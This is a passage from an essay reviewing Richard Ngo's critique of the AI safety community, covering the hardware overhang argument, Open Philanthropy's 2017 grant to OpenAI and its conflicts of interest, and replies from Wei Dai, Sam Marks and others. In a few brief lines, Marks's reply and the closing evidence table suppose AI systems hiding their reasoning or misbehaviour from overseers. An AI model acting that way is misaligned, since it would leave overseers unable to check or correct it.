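One commenter replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. Everyone agreed that capabilities work would bring powerful AI sooner. The claim was that AI would then advance more slowly from one level of ability to the next, because fewer chips would exist at the time. This would hold even if AI systems started improving their own software, since they would have less hardware to run on. The same commenter granted that impressive demonstrations can undermine this effect by attracting money for more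 hardware. Another commenter thought self-improving AI now looked likely to arrive just as spending on chips was growing fastest, which would be close to the worst possible timing.

The overhang argument works best when a resource has a firm limit, such as the number of chips that existing factories can make in a year. It is a poor defence of ChatGPT, because ChatGPT gave investors a reason to pay for more factories.

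### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million, then its largest grant. OpenAI, a non-profit at the time, had asked only about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years to spend as it wished. Holden Karnofsky would join its board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member, and visit about once a week.

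Open Philanthropy gave these reasons:

- It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, rather than from the work its money paid for.
- If AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risks.
- Nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, so it was better to be close to an important company and react as things changed.

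Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, and it listed Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?" among its sources. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI.

The conflicts of interest were serious. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. But it said it had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI one of the two most important organisations in the field, so two of those advisers were assessing their own employer.

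The grant may also have been a larger share of OpenAI's funding than it seemed at the time. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, of which $30 million would have been 3 per cent. Ngo points to a report that donors gave only $133 million, which would make Open Philanthropy's share about 23 per cent. In October of the same year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a $3.75 million grant to MIRI, also spread over three years, so OpenAI was getting eight times as much each year. Ngo thinks Karnofsky favoured prestigious institutions over the people who had seen the danger first.

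Some people objected at the time. The blogger Ben Hoffman suspected that OpenAI was not working on problems relevant to superintelligence. If so, he argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, it would draw attention and money away from groups that were, such as MIRI and FHI. In the discussion of his *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, one participant noted that defending Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as hidden funding for a good safety programme would contradict Open Philanthropy's stated reasons.

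Karnofsky held the board seat for a few years. According to a reply in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but it is hard to establish what any board member has changed. The reply also rejects the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. That seems right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when the grant was made, and Altman had reportedly been relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined.

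Dario and Daniela Amodei became vice-presidents of OpenAI and then left to help found Anthropic. Karnofsky had married Daniela by then, and said that the couple's shares in Anthropic gave him about as large a conflict of interest as anyone could have. If Open Philanthropy meant its $30 million to buy influence over OpenAI, there is little public evidence that it did. The funding also gave OpenAI the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI risk.

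### The replies to Ngo

Wei Dai thought Ngo had been too kind to MIRI. Ngo had criticised Karnofsky for eight years of misjudging AI, but had not mentioned that MIRI spent about as long on its plan for a small team to build a Friendly AI. Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that plan.

Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had described it around 2013 and, as far as he could find, did not clearly drop it until much later. Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, had also told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious attempt to build human-level AI. Dai added that by 2016 MIRI had largely turned to a more limited design, an AI that would do one decisive task to make the world safer.

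Ngo answered that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully". The plan began with developing a theory of intelligent agents, and when MIRI did not succeed, it had built nothing dangerous. Ngo's argument is stronger on the harm actually done. But the plan was harmless mainly because its first stage failed, so its harmlessness is no reason to trust the planners' judgment, which was Dai's point. Dai's low opinion of human strategy had also led him to turn down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

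Another commenter, evidently Taylor, asked what the balance between alignment and capabilities would have been if nobody had publicly tried to work on alignment. She also saw a tension in Ngo's praise for deep scientific insight, because people who understood how minds work could use that knowledge to build more powerful ones. Ngo agreed this was an important gap in his case.

A simpler explanation is that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, particularly while AI was weak. Drawing attention to the importance of advanced AI was also bound to make some people want to build it. The commenter who proposed this doubted that anyone had made a mistake, because there may have been no better option. This could explain the outcome without self-deception. But researchers who know that capabilities are easier to advance have even more reason to avoid projects that advance both capabilities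 and alignment.

Many of Ngo's readers believe the world is better off with safety-minded people running AI companies. One argued that if everyone worried about AI had stayed away, Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on anyway, and nobody at the top would now be warning politicians about the danger. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff gave some support to this, saying that in 2018 the company advised researchers to answer questions about human extinction by calling such fears science-fiction alarmism. Changing this took months of argument inside the company, and the arrival of Irving and other safety researchers helped.

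Ngo thinks this reasoning can be circular. A company says it needs to stay ahead so that it can do good later. When the time comes to slow down, it decides that the world is safer if it continues, because slowing down would reduce its influence. He credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, but notes that it later began to advance the frontier of AI capabilities and that no employee publicly resigned over the change.

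The most detailed reply came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to judge. He accepted that alignment work had often made AI more profitable, and said he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He added that if those choices had made things worse, he would have to rethink his career. But he thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to zero. He argued that AI systems could have been much worse. They might have used their abilities to cause havoc, hidden their reasoning from people, or been useless for any task without an automatic test of success. He also defended starting with RLHF on scientific grounds, because a researcher who skipped it and tried debate could not tell whether an improvement came from the debate or from the human feedback.

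Ngo agreed that several things had gone better than expected but put most of this down to luck. He compared the situation to the years before the First World War, when each country could find sensible-sounding reasons to arm itself. Marks liked the comparison but thought it applied mainly to people who want their favourite AI company to win. He suggested that others might be more like medics, or like engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps their army fight. Ngo thought the engineers were close to Marks's own case. He then imagined a group that sets out to prevent the war and ends up designing such weapons. Marks did not think most people who want to improve the world should work on helping their favourite AI company win, and suggested places such as METR, Redwood Research and the companies' safety teams.

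People disagree partly because they compare the present with different imaginary worlds. If the alignment community had never existed, people would probably know less about aligning a model as capable as today's, as one of the participants most sympathetic to Ngo said. But the same participant thought people would know more if everyone in the community had worked only on safety, because most of Anthropic's staff, for example, now work on capabilities. Nobody can observe either world, and estimates of the acceleration are guesses. One commenter estimated that the whole community sped up AI by no more than two to four years.

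The two kinds of work are also hard to separate. "Safetywashing" reported that on about half of the safety tests it examined, scores closely tracked a model's general ability. A company can improve its results on such tests just by making its models more capable.

### What evidence would favour each side?

| Question | Would support Ngo | Would support his critics |
|---|---|---|
| How much does RLHF add to a chatbot that has already learned from good written examples? | Ordinary users strongly prefer the version with RLHF | Ordinary users barely notice a difference |
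| How close were companies without safety researchers to building something like ChatGPT in 2022? | Years away | Months away |
| When did safety arguments enter company decisions? | Usually after someone had already decided to go ahead | Early enough to stop or change projects |
| What do safety-minded companies do when caution would cost them their lead? | They carry on | They slow down |
| Do current alignment methods still work as AI becomes more capable? | AI systems learn to hide misbehaviour from their overseers | Each generation helps people to check the next |

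Researchers could answer the first question by training one base model in both ways and testing both versions on people who had no part in the training. Emails and planning documents could help with the second and third. Answering the last would show whether the defenders' methods were good enough, but not whether the same methods would have arrived in time without the acceleration.

Ngo wants people in the field to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit when those beliefs turn out to be false. For example, if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic would not advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company began advancing them. Open Philanthropy did something like this in 2017, when it wrote that before renewing the grant, it would ask whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing AI risks, and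 whether the partnership was helping it to become one.
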